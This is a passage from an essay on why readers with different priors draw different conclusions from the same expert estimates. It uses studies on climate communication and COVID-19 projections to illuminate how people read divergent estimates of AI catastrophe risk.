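A minority of experts can also win readers over. Johnson and Slovic told Oregon respondents that most scientists thought a hazard's risk was low and a few thought it was higher, though still low in absolute terms. Most respondents assumed the worst and doubted that the majority was right. The New Jersey respondents agreed. They also thought scientists based their estimates more on ideology or keeping their jobs than on scientific judgment, which would give them a reason to dismiss any expert they chose.

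In a laboratory experiment, Qiao (2026), *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, tested how a wish alone affects the choice between rival explanations. A computer picks one of two urns, X or Y, and separately picks one of two carts. Each cart has its own X and Y, filled with different mixes of purple and orange balls. The participant sees the colour of one ball but not which cart it came from, and states the probability that the urn was X. The carts represent the rival explanations, because the same purple ball can point to X if it came from one cart and to Y if it came from the other.

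Suppose that in cart A, urn X is 80 percent purple and urn Y is 20 percent, while in cart B, X is 20 percent purple and Y is 90 percent. Someone draws a purple ball. If it came from cart A, the chance that the urn was X is 80 percent. If it came from cart B, the chance is 18 percent. Purple is slightly more common in cart B overall (55 percent against 50), so a person who picks the better-fitting cart and ignores the other will say 18 percent, while a person who weighs both carts will say 48. Now suppose that both people want the urn to be X, and this distorts their comparison of the carts just enough to swap the 55 and the 50. The person who weighs both carts moves from 48 percent to 51, while the person who picks one moves from 18 to 80.

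Qiao created the wish by having both urns pay the same in one block of tasks and X pay more in another, without changing the odds. This avoids the problem with the climate studies, because a participant who leans towards X in the second block has no better grounds for believing in X than before. On average, the wish raised the stated probability of X by only 1.7 percentage points. More than 60 percent of participants were weighers, who moved by 0.5 points, while about 17 percent were pickers, who moved by 8.4. An alternative analysis put the share of pickers at about a third. In a separate survey, people with more extreme views on economic questions were more likely to be pickers.

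The two clusters in Field's survey of AI researchers look much like the two carts, although the experiment used coloured balls and its participants were choosing between explanations rather than experts. A reader who decides that AI systems are controllable tools, and then listens only to experts who share that premise, will end up with a very low estimate of the risk. A small change of mind about the premise could make that estimate very high.

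### Choosing the question

A reader can also get the number she prefers without dismissing anybody. The 1 percent in the newspaper might be for extinction by 2050 and the 25 percent for any permanent loss of human control. Ruth can then choose the low figure because she thinks people mean extinction when they say "doom," while Martin can choose the high one because he thinks losing control forever would be just as bad.

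The condition attached to an estimate can lead people to different numbers in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the risk at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Ruth expects slow progress, so she can honestly quote the 2 percent. But if she leaves out the condition, Martin will take 2 percent as the panel's view of the risk, without knowing that it also depends on her own forecast of AI progress.

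No experiment seems to have tested whether people choose among definitions to suit their beliefs, but there is evidence that a small change in the question changes the number people take from a single distribution. Kause and colleagues describe research in which American residents and Norwegian students looked at a graph of the probabilities of different climate outcomes and gave much higher values when asked what "can" happen than when asked what "will" happen. Someone worried about AI naturally asks how bad it could get, while someone who isn't worried asks what will probably happen. Both are good questions, but from the same list of estimates the first person will take a number near the top and the second will take one near the middle.

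### Treating disagreement as ignorance

Finally, a reader may take no number from the range. She may reason that if experts can't agree on whether the chance is 1 percent or 25 percent, they don't know, and she might as well trust her own judgment.

Suppose Ruth started at 0.5 percent and Martin at 40, and both would put the experts' average at 13. If each averages that figure with their own, Ruth moves to about 7 percent and Martin to about 27, which halves the distance between them. If each decides that the experts are ignorant, they keep their original numbers, both of which are outside the experts' range. That could not happen if they had only guessed how the estimates were distributed within the range or left out a few experts.

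Many people take a range as a sign of ignorance or deception. Johnson and Slovic report that the New Jersey respondents most often thought industry experts had given a range because they did not know the risk (44 percent). Another 32 percent suspected deception, usually to make the risk look smaller. Only 15 percent mentioned problems with data or analysis, and 9 percent thought the experts were protecting themselves from blame. Decision Research's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes reactions across several such studies as mixed. People tended to think an organization was more honest for giving a range, but perhaps also less competent.

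If readers set the experts aside, their existing attitudes should predict their reactions better than the wording of the estimate does. Johnson and Slovic (1995), in *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, reported a similar pattern in their early experiments, where general attitudes to risk seemed to affect people's reactions to environmental problems more than the presentation of uncertainty did. In Qiao's experiment, roughly a fifth of participants were "Non-movers", presumably because their answers stayed near the starting odds whatever colour of ball they saw. Neither result shows that people ignored the evidence because the experts disagreed, since they may not have cared about the numbers or may have found them too hard to use.

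The New Jersey survey also asked why experts disagree about industrial risks. Fifty-five percent of respondents blamed a combination of incompetence, self-interest and limited knowledge, and 14 percent chose limited scientific knowledge alone. Only a few people with technical training mentioned conflicting models or differences of professional judgment, the explanations most experts would give for their own disagreements.

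## What does climate communication show?

Researchers have most often used climate change to study how people with opposed views read the same expert evidence. Unlike AI risk, climate change has a clear majority view among experts. *Uncertainty, scepticism and attitudes towards climate change* (Corner, Whitmarsh and Xenias, 2012) cites a 2009 survey in which 97 percent of active climate scientists agreed that human activity is contributing to climate change. A reader who thinks the experts are evenly split is therefore wrong, and researchers can measure by how much.

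### Who counts as an expert

Readers can decide that some of the experts on a list aren't really experts. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested this on about 1,500 American adults. Participants read the CV of a fictional scientist with a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They also read one of two excerpts from his book, assigned at random. In one, he called human-caused climate change a danger beyond reasonable dispute, and in the other he called it premature to blame human activity.

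The researchers then asked whether the man was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. When he warned of danger, 88 percent of people with egalitarian and communal values said yes, compared with 23 percent of people who favoured hierarchy and individualism. When he doubted the danger, people who favoured hierarchy and individualism were more willing to accept him as an expert. His qualifications were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from what he concluded.

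The two groups also disagreed about what most scientists believe, and this experiment suggests how that could happen. Someone who accepts the experts she agrees with and rejects the others will come to believe that most experts agree with her, even if she never misreads a survey.

### Conflicting articles and surprising news

Corner and colleagues gave 173 psychology students at Cardiff University, 155 of them women, two invented newspaper editorials, one supporting the case for concern about climate change and one attacking it. The editorials were about the science for 88 of the students and about politics and morals for the other 85. The students answered 17 questions about climate change before and after reading, and the researchers split the students at the median into a more sceptical and a less sceptical half.

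Each half of the students preferred the editorial on its own side. On a scale from −2 to 2, the less sceptical students rated the supportive editorial 0.45 for convincingness and the sceptical one −0.36. The more sceptical students rated them 0.01 and 0.46. This is biased assimilation, as in the death penalty study. The one exception was that sceptical students found the two science editorials about equally reliable. Prior beliefs may have less influence on how people judge facts and figures than on how they judge political opinion.

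Both halves of the students became slightly more sceptical, so their views did not move apart. The average across all the students went from −0.24 to −0.16 on a scale where 2 is the most sceptical answer. But when asked whether their views had changed, the less sceptical half reported becoming more convinced about climate change and the other half less convinced. The experiment had no control group that read nothing, so some of the small shift may come from answering the same questions twice.

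Skill with numbers doesn't seem to prevent this kind of bias. In Hutmacher and colleagues' British samples, people who were better with numbers made fewer errors in reading invented data on climate policy, but their errors favoured their own side as much as other people's errors did.

For *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* (2016), Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recruited 302 Americans online and sorted them into strong, moderate and weak believers in man-made climate change. They told everyone that many scientists expected warming of up to 6 degrees Fahrenheit and asked for an estimate. Then they asked half of the participants to assume that scientists had revised the forecast down to between 1 and 5 degrees, and the other half that scientists had revised it up to between 7 and 11. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the study's numbers in a 2018 lecture, *How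 do People Really Think about Climate Change*.

| Belief in man-made climate change | First estimate | Change after good news (1 to 5 degrees) | Change after bad news (7 to 11 degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6.3 | −0.9 | Nearly +2 |
| Moderate | 5.9 | About −1.5 | About +1.5 |
| Weak | 3.6 | About −1 | About 0 |

Strong believers changed their estimates more after bad news, and weak believers changed theirs more after good news. The two groups started 2.7 degrees apart. If each group's average is a fair starting point for both halves of the experiment, the gap was about 2.8 degrees after good news and more than 4.5 degrees after bad news.

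The most striking result in the table, the zero for weak believers who got bad news, did not hold up when the researchers reran the experiment without first mentioning 6 degrees. This time, weak believers raised their estimates by 1.4 degrees on bad news and lowered them by 1.85 on good news. Strong believers again moved more on bad news (2.3 degrees, against 1.4 on good news), so the asymmetry between the groups remained.

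Sunstein offers two explanations. One is motivated reasoning. For someone who has campaigned on climate change for years, a forecast of less warming than expected also implies that she was too alarmed. The other explanation does not depend on what people want to believe. Suppose Joe's best guess is 6 degrees of warming, which he gives a 30 percent chance. He gives 7 degrees 20 percent and 5 degrees 10 percent, and spreads the rest thinly over other values. Suppose a new forecast makes the forecast figure two and a half times as likely relative to the others. A forecast of 7 degrees raises that figure's weight from 20 to 50, above the 30 for 6 degrees, so Joe's best guess moves to 7. A forecast of 5 degrees raises its weight only from 10 to 25, so his best guess stays at 6, even though he treated both forecasts the same way. The researchers asked people only for their best guess, not their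 whole distribution, so they could not rule this out.

The researchers suggested that exposure to varied evidence may increase polarization, but they inferred this from participants who each received only one of the two pieces of news. Corner and colleagues gave everyone both sides, and the two groups shifted in the same direction. Their design is probably closer to the situation of a reader who sees a range of AI estimates.

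Kube, Wullenkord and colleagues (2024), in *How people update their beliefs about climate change*, object that a single invented forecast is not enough to measure how people update their beliefs. They ran two preregistered experiments, with 278 and 306 people, in which participants estimated the chance that each of 16 consequences of climate change, such as flooding or shortages of drinking water, would affect them. After each estimate, participants saw the current scientific figure and answered again. They did not respond more to good news than to bad. This contradicts the earlier experiment less than it seems to, because moderate believers in that experiment had no general preference for good news either. The disputed claim is that strong and weak believers respond more to opposite kinds of news, and the main test in the newer experiments looked at participants as a whole.

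### What readers take "likely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, expresses many of its probabilities in words and defines each word numerically in its reports. Words let authors who disagree about the exact figure agree on the same sentence, but each reader has to turn the word back into a number.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois what probability each of 13 IPCC sentences was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the probability words, some could also look up the IPCC's definitions at any time, and others saw a numerical range printed beside the word in every sentence.

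| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading, words alone or with a table to look up | Median reading, range printed in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers took the extreme terms to mean less extreme probabilities. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70 percent, and when the sentence gave no numbers, the typical volunteer saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Being able to look up the definitions helped only a little. Printing the numerical range in the sentence cut the share of best guesses outside the official definition from 53 to 41 percent.

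The role of readers' own views is less clear. In the Illinois experiment, Budescu and colleagues found no consistent pattern. People who were more concerned about the environment gave higher numbers for "very likely" but not for the other terms. When the team later surveyed a national sample of Americans, interpretations varied with ideology and beliefs about climate change, but adding the numbers helped people whatever their views.

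*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean about 70 percent. Printing numbers next to the words doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

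Budescu also thinks some of the IPCC's definitions are wrong for ordinary readers, because "very likely" and "very unlikely" cover much narrower ranges of probability in the reports than in everyday speech. His team derived new cut-off points from how Americans said they used the words. About 40 percent of British and Australian readers' interpretations matched the new definitions, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's own.

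A vaguely described event can also change how people read the probability word attached to it. The Illinois volunteers gave "likely" a higher number in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a 4-metre rise in sea level, perhaps because they could interpret the first event as something milder. A phrase such as "AI catastrophe" is open to even more interpretations.

This matters for AI because many estimates of the risk are low. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent could call it "very unlikely" by the IPCC's definitions. The typical Illinois reader would take that to mean 33 percent, or 17 percent if the range were printed alongside. Both figures are above the 10 percent at which Ruth and Martin would vote for the licensing law, while the expert's is below it.

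### Telling people that scientists agree

Many people don't know how far climate scientists agree, and campaigners have tried telling them. The usual message is that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The largest international trial is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), with 10,527 participants. They were volunteers, and more than two-thirds had a university degree, so they don't represent their countries. Before seeing any message, 72 percent of participants underestimated the consensus, and estimates across the whole sample were 12 percentage points too low on average.

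The message corrected much of this. It raised people's estimates of the consensus by d = 0.47, where d is the difference between the average answers of two groups, divided by how much individuals typically vary. If answers follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw the message gave a higher figure than about 68 percent of those who didn't, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect.

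People's own beliefs about climate change moved much less, by d = 0.06 to 0.10, where 0.10 corresponds to about 54 percent on the same measure. The effect on worry was 0.05, which was within the margin of error, and the message did not directly change support for public action. Earlier reviews, mostly of research on Americans, had also found large effects on perceived consensus and small effects on personal belief. A longer version of the message, which added that 88 percent of experts call climate change a crisis, worked no better.

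The 97 percent message worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less and on people further to the right, apparently because they had more room to change their answers. In the experiment on invented scientists, by contrast, distrustful readers rejected the individual expert. The results may differ because a whole profession is harder to dismiss than one expert. The researchers testing the message also asked a simple question with a known answer, and people can accept that scientists agree without agreeing with them.

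Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, examined what else people conclude from a message that scientists agree. They reasoned that if 97 percent of scientists agree, either the scientists are skilled enough to have found the truth or something is biasing them all. They asked a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans to imagine that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change. At each level, participants rated their own belief in human-caused climate change and the skill and bias of the scientists on each side.

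Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by about 0.24 points on a 100-point scale. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists in the majority by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. These changed opinions of the scientists, mostly of their skill, accounted for about 45 percent of the effect on belief. That share was 40 percent in one follow-up experiment and 9 percent in another, so its size is quite uncertain.

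The 0.24 figure also helps to explain the weak results across 27 countries. If people underestimate the consensus by 12 points, correcting them completely should raise their belief by only about 3 points out of 100. This calculation is rough because the two projects measured belief differently, but it suggests we should expect small effects even when a message corrects people's estimate of the consensus.

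More agreement among experts does not always convince people more. Orchinik and colleagues found that 54 percent of participants lowered their belief in climate change when the imagined consensus rose from 97 to 99 percent. People who thought the scientists were more skilled were less likely to react this way. Some participants also read a paragraph on the long history of climate science, which raised belief by about a further 2.4 points. A paragraph on the institutions that guard against bias had a less certain effect.

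### Uncertainty as a public argument

Budescu and colleagues observe that some critics of the IPCC use the uncertainty it reports as an excuse to dismiss its findings altogether. The political consultant Frank Luntz recommended something similar in a 2002 memo, which advised US Republicans to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the climate debate.

Scientists were, and are, unsure exactly how much the planet will warm and how that will affect particular regions. A critic points to this uncertainty and concludes that scientists don't know whether people are warming the planet at all, which is a separate question. The critic also has to focus on the chance that warming will be lower than the central forecast and ignore the chance that it will be higher. A reader who took the whole range seriously would have reason to worry more as well as less.

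The argument also depends on an audience that treats uncertainty as ignorance, as many of the New Jersey respondents did. Corner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people counted mixed evidence more heavily against scientific arguments than against other kinds, perhaps because they expected science to be consistent.

Finally, the audience must not know how many experts are on each side. News reports often left this unclear by quoting one scientist who accepted human-caused warming and one who doubted it. Even if both quotations were accurate and the article never used the word "uncertainty", a reader would naturally assume that scientists were evenly split. The Cardiff students likewise read one editorial on each side, and afterwards those in both halves thought that scientists agreed less and that the evidence was less reliable. That was a reasonable inference from the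 two editorials, but the pair did not represent the balance of scientific opinion.

It is hard to know how much such arguments changed public opinion. Between 2003 and 2008, the share of people in Britain who thought claims about climate change were exaggerated rose from 15 to 29 percent, but public uncertainty on most other points stayed the same. Uncertainty doesn't have to discourage action. Corner and colleagues cite experiments in which people became more willing to act when told that precautions might prevent losses.

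### What carries over to AI

Readers of climate news judge scientists by their conclusions and take "very unlikely" to mean one chance in three. These findings probably apply to AI as well, because neither habit depends on the subject being climate. Consensus messages are harder to apply to AI, because they need a statement that nearly every expert accepts.

The closest equivalent in the AI surveys to the 97 percent consensus on climate change is probably Field's finding that 77 percent of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That figure is well below 97 percent, comes from a far smaller sample, and does not show how large the risk is.

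Anyone summarizing expert estimates of the risk has to choose a cut-off, and that choice can determine the message. Ruth could accurately say that at least half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk at 5 percent or less, and Martin that about half put it at 10 percent or more, because they would be citing different questions from the survey. The question "Do humans cause warming?" needs no cut-off because the answer is yes or no.

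Telling people that experts are split may also make the experts look less competent. In the experiment by Orchinik and colleagues, a drop from 97 to 50 percent agreement would lower the majority's perceived skill by about 7 points out of 100 and their perceived bias by about 5. If the public judges AI researchers the same way, it may find them less competent than climate scientists but also less likely to be conspiring. This is speculative, because disagreement over whether a risk exceeds 10 percent differs from disagreement over whether something is happening.

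Climate scientists can also put bounds on warming, which thermometers have recorded in the past and will record in the future. A forecast of 1 to 5 degrees can therefore turn out wrong, and new data can narrow it. No one has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate how often they happen. The range of AI estimates, from below 0.01 to 99 percent, only spans the most extreme opinions anyone has given, and it rules out almost nothing.

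The climate trials suggest that people will correct a mistaken picture of what experts think, even if they distrust the experts. The same could be true for a divided field if the message described the full distribution of answers. But in the trials, correcting the picture of expert opinion barely changed people's own beliefs about the climate, even though 97 percent of the experts agreed. Ruth and Martin might come to agree on how many researchers gave each answer and still disagree about the danger of AI almost as much as before.

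## What does the COVID-19 pandemic show?

In March 2020, two projections of how many Americans the new coronavirus would kill came out a day apart, one of 2.2 million and the other of about 10,000.

The high figure came from Imperial College London, where Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues simulated epidemics in Great Britain and the United States for *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020). They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that about 0.9 percent of infected people would die. They estimated that if nobody changed their behaviour, 81 percent of the population would catch the virus, and 510,000 people would die in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The team called this scenario unlikely. Their estimate for Britain fell to about 250,000 deaths with three months of moderate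 measures, and to between 8,700 and 39,000 over two years with the strictest package they modelled.

John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, gave the low figure in his essay *A fiasco in the making?* (2020). He started from a cruise ship on which about 700 people had caught the virus and seven had died. From this, he estimated a death rate of 0.125 percent among infected Americans and considered anything from 0.05 to 1 percent reasonable. He then took 0.3 percent as a mid-range guess, assumed that 1 percent of Americans would catch the virus, and arrived at 10,000 deaths.

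The two projections differ by a factor of 220, but the death rates differ only by a factor of three, and Imperial's 0.9 percent is inside Ioannidis's range. Most of the gap comes from the share of people infected, which was 81 percent in one calculation and 1 percent in the other. Both figures were conditional estimates, with very different conditions. According to SPS's *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, a summary for the health service, another group that also modelled the United Kingdom without any measures projected 350,000 deaths. That is much closer to Imperial's 510,000.

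People often left out the conditions when they used the figures to argue about lockdowns. The Daily Wire, a conservative American news site, presented Ioannidis's essay as a sign that many countries' measures were "likely way out of line". Another site ran the headline *WHO's COVID Fatality Rate May Be 27 Times Too High*. The headline writer had evidently divided the World Health Organization's rate of 3.4 percent by 0.125 percent. Dividing by 1 percent, the top of Ioannidis's range, would have given a factor of about 3. On the other side, the Imperial team used their projections to argue that suppressing the virus was the only workable strategy, and their results informed British policy. *The belief that politics drive scientific research* describes news personalities who responded by attacking the character of the "so called experts" behind the model.

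*The Ioannidis Affair*, a defence of Ioannidis in Scientific American that the magazine later corrected in several places, points out that he also allowed for a death toll on the scale of the 1918 flu. *Covid-19's known unknowns*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, describes the public argument as one of "duelling certitudes". It also criticizes the Imperial team for writing "approximately 510,000" when their uncertainty justified only "half a million".

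Experts who disagree about the size of a danger may still agree about what to do. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* reports 17 models' projections of the epidemic in a medium-sized American county under different reopening plans. Projected infections varied widely, but the plans ranked in much the same order across models.

### Choosing what to read

Most people in 2020 saw these projections in the news, where they could choose which articles to read. *Biases in Information Selection and Processing* (Faia, Fuster and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments on that choice, conducted with American adults in May 2020. The effect sizes come from the 2021 working paper and may differ slightly in the journal version.

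The 2,440 participants in the first experiment rated how worried they were about the pandemic and made several estimates, including the chances that it would kill more than 200,000 Americans by the end of the year and that unemployment would then be above 20 percent. Each person chose to read about either health or the economy, then picked one of two headlines. One health headline was "New data suggest the coronavirus is less deadly than we thought", and the other was about two leading models projecting a steep rise in deaths. Half of the participants, chosen at random, then received the article they had picked, and the other half received the one they had turned down.

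Pessimists, like Martin, tended to pick the pessimistic headline. Each extra point on a 20-point scale of worry raised the chance of picking it by about one percentage point, so someone at 15 was about 10 percentage points more likely to pick it than someone at 5. If people had chosen by wishful thinking, the most worried would have picked the good news.

People also thought less of an article they had turned down. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 0.4 points lower for informativeness and 0.6 points lower for reliability than people who had picked it. They were 5 percentage points less likely to remember its headline. When the researchers let participants spend up to $50 of research money on advertising the outlet, whose name they did not know, people with the unwanted article spent about $4.50 less, against an average of $26.50. A reader could reasonably find an article more informative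 if she picked it because she knew little about its subject, but that would not make it more reliable.

The effect on beliefs is harder to interpret. Among people who read the same article, those who had picked it shifted their beliefs further in its direction than those who had not. Faia and colleagues measured this by adding the gap among readers of the pessimistic article to the gap among readers of the optimistic one. For beliefs about the chances of mass deaths and mass unemployment, the total was 4.2 to 4.6 percentage points among people who read about health and 7.7 to 11.3 points among those who read about the economy.

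Faia and colleagues take this as a sign that people discount news they did not want. But the same gaps would appear if people who picked the pessimistic headline grew more pessimistic relative to everyone else, whatever they read. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no group that read nothing. Beliefs certainly drifted somewhat, since even people who read about a sharp rise in deaths became, on average, less likely to expect more than 200,000 deaths. The reliability ratings don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of biased assimilation.

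### When the source has a name

In the second experiment, 1,571 people chose between a pessimistic headline, "Coronavirus pandemic to likely last two years", and an optimistic one about scientists' hopes for a quick vaccine. Everyone received the article they chose. The pessimistic article came from Fox News, which leans conservative, and the optimistic one from the *New York Times*, which leans liberal. Faia and colleagues picked this combination because most people would expect the reverse. Some participants saw the outlets' names before choosing, some only afterwards, and some never.

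| Effect on the chance of choosing the pessimistic article | Source hidden | Source shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Being more pessimistic beforehand (by one standard deviation) | +5.4 points | +1.3 points, too small to tell from zero |
| Being liberal | +8 to +9 points | −16 to −18 points |

Without the outlets' names, pessimists and liberals leaned towards the pessimistic article. With the names, prior beliefs about the pandemic no longer predicted the choice, and liberals avoided Fox News even though its headline matched what they tended to think. In ordinary news, an outlet's tone usually matches its politics, so its name would more often reinforce the effect of a reader's prior beliefs than cancel it.

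Knowing the source of an article changed what people chose much more than what they believed. Liberals who learned only after choosing that their pessimistic article came from Fox News spent about $17 less on advertising it, relative to the other groups. But they revised their forecasts about as much as liberals who never learned the source, and their support for lockdowns increased more. Perhaps they reasoned that if even Fox News was worried, things must be bad. This matters for AI because lists of p(doom) estimates usually attach a name to each one.

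### Projections that change

Criticism can also reduce trust more when it comes from an unexpected source. Kreps and Kriner (2020), both political scientists, ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020 to see how politicians and the media affected trust in COVID-19 models. Criticism from Democrats reduced trust more than criticism from Republicans did, probably because people expected Democrats to defend the models.

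Kreps and Kriner also tested different ways of talking about uncertainty. Stressing it reduced trust in some contexts, while playing it down raised support in the short term. But when a projection later changed, that gain shrank, and in some cases people trusted science less.

Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey found a similar downside in early April 2020, when they showed 1,900 Americans the latest official projection of deaths and reminded some of them that President Trump had earlier played down the virus. The people who got the reminder were less likely to revise their own forecasts in response to the projection, and they reported less trust in the government. They may have been biased, or they may have had good reason to discount a government that had changed its story.

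### Giving everyone a fact

Faia and colleagues studied what people choose to read. In December 2020, Rothwell, Makridis and colleagues worked with Gallup to show each of 5,009 American adults one of nine short, accurate statements, assigned at random (*Information, partisanship, and preferences in a pandemic*, 2023). The comparison group read that new cases had just reached a daily record. Others read more reassuring statements, such as that children under 15 accounted for 0.09 percent of deaths, or that American paediatricians wanted pupils back in school. Everyone then answered 15 questions about policies, their own plans and their beliefs.

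The paediatricians' statement raised support for in-person schooling by 15 percentage points, nearly as much as the 18-point gap between Republicans (72 percent) and Democrats (54 percent). Of all 120 comparisons, 47 showed a statistically significant effect, averaging 7.4 points. Democrats and Republicans mostly responded alike. Their responses differed significantly in 16 percent of the tests on policy and in none of the tests on plans such as eating out.

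Beliefs about the pandemic, such as whether it was under control locally, hardly changed. But reassuring statements raised Democrats' confidence more than Republicans', which brought the two parties slightly closer.

Rothwell and colleagues conclude that the parties disagreed partly because they had seen different information, and that they did not interpret new information very differently. This fits what Guess and Coppock found with guns and the minimum wage. But every effect was measured against people who had just read an alarming statement, so some of the 15 points may reflect that statement's influence. People also answered straight away, and the researchers did not check whether the effects lasted. Most importantly, each person saw a single clear fact, whereas someone who sees projections of 10,000 and 2.2 million deaths side by side has to choose between them, as Faia's participants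 chose between headlines.

### Optimism that came and went

People's tendency to revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad news appears to have weakened during the pandemic. In *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people in France to estimate their own risk of various misfortunes, showed them how common each one really is, and asked them to estimate again. Learning that the true rate was 25 percent was good news for someone who had estimated 40 percent and bad news for someone who had estimated 10 percent.

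People usually respond more to good news than to bad in this task, as did the 30 participants tested in October 2019. This bias disappeared among the 34 people tested during the first lockdown in 2020 and was still much weaker than before the pandemic among the 31 tested in May 2021. By June 2022, when France had lifted its state of emergency, the bias had returned among another 28 people. During the pandemic, people responded less to good news, but their response to bad news did not clearly change.

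The groups were small and mostly made up of different people, but 28 participants took the test both before and during the pandemic, and they showed the same change. So the tendency to favour good news about risks is not fixed, and it may fade when danger feels close. The Americans who chose headlines in May 2020 also showed no wishful thinking, but they still favoured what they already believed. The French task did not test for that bias, so its results don't suggest that people in a crisis would read a range of expert estimates more fairly.

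### Outcomes that arrived within weeks

Events tested the estimates sooner in the pandemic than they have for climate change or AI. In the week ending 22 April 2020, COVID-19 killed an average of 2,715 Americans a day, according to the official figures that Rothwell and colleagues gave their participants. That is about 19,000 deaths in the week, nearly twice the total that Ioannidis had calculated 36 days earlier. By the time Science-Based Medicine's *What the heck happened to John Ioannidis?* appeared, COVID-19 had killed about 0.17 percent of all Americans. Even if every American had caught the virus, the death rate among infected people could not have been lower than that, so the bottom of Ioannidis's range was too low.

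Pessimists about unemployment were also wrong. American deaths passed 200,000 in September, but unemployment in October was 6.9 percent, far below the 20 percent that Faia and colleagues had asked about.

Imperial's projection of 2.2 million deaths was never tested, because it assumed that governments and ordinary people would not react, and they did. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* (2024) says that Imperial's model wildly exaggerated outcomes such as daily deaths. Supporters of the lockdowns can reply that deaths were lower because the precautions worked.

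The parties still disagreed on policy after nine months of data. In December 2020, 68 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats in the Gallup sample supported indoor dining. Some of that gap reflects different priorities, but trust also mattered. For *A darkening spring*, Priniski and Holyoak (2022) surveyed 850 Americans on 13 March 2020 and another 1,610 in April and May. Early skepticism about the virus came largely from existing distrust of Democratic politicians and medical scientists. By the first wave of cases, that skepticism had become tied to a wider set of beliefs, which probably made it harder to change with any single statistic.

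Forecasts of how fast AI will advance can also prove right or wrong within a few years, but estimates of the chance of catastrophe cannot. Suppose Martin puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 40 percent, Ruth puts it at 0.5 percent, and both think the danger is about the same every year. Martin would then give a 93 percent chance of getting through the next ten years safely, and Ruth a 99.9 percent chance. If ten years passed without a catastrophe, someone who had started out thinking each equally likely to be right would now favour Ruth by only 52 to 48.

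## When is a selective reading a bias, and when is it reasonable?

The committee will vote on the licensing law before Ruth and Martin can find out which experts are right, so each of them has to decide which experts to trust. If they trust different experts, they will draw different conclusions from the same panel, and that alone doesn't show that either is biased.

### Trust as a weight

Suppose half of a panel puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and the other half puts it at 30 percent. Ruth thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the low camp is right, so her own estimate should be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 percent. Martin thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the high camp is right, so his estimate should be 27.1 percent. Someone who trusts the camps equally should arrive at 15.5 percent. If Ruth and Martin each support a law only when the risk is above 10 percent, Ruth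 votes against it and Martin votes for it. Both have taken both camps into account, and 3 of Ruth's 3.9 points come from the camp she thinks is probably wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how far these weights should move. Ruth multiplies her odds on the high camp by how many times more likely the evidence would be if that camp were right than if the low camp were. Suppose a new finding is four times as likely if the high camp is right. Ruth's odds in favour of the low camp fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, and her estimate rises to 9.9 percent. Martin's estimate rises only to 29.2 percent. A second finding of the same strength would take Ruth to 19.6 percent, past the threshold. So shared evidence brings the two together, as long as they agree on what each finding means. But the rule doesn't determine their starting odds.

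People can have good reasons to start from different odds. Ruth might favour the superforecasters, who gave the lower estimates in the 2022 tournament, because they have a measured track record. Martin might object that this record covers only questions that resolved within about two years, and prefer people who know how AI systems work. Ruth could answer that people who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers.

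Suspicion of an expert's motives can also be reasonable. In *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication*, Oktar and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 626 and 555 Americans, on advice about money, property and medicine. People discounted the advice when the speaker stood to gain by misleading them, but less so when the speaker seemed kind. When speaker and listener would both profit, the speaker's incentives made people trust the advice more. These responses closely matched a model of how a rational listener would respond. So Ruth isn't biased just because she distrusts people who profit from playing up the danger, though she might be if she never applied the same suspicion to people who profit from playing it down.

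### How one piece of evidence can push two people apart

Ruth and Martin moved in the same direction when the new finding came in. But two readers of the same evidence can move in opposite directions without either reasoning badly. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows this, contrary to what people have often assumed. In one of its examples, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob believes Jones is playing white and concludes the reverse.

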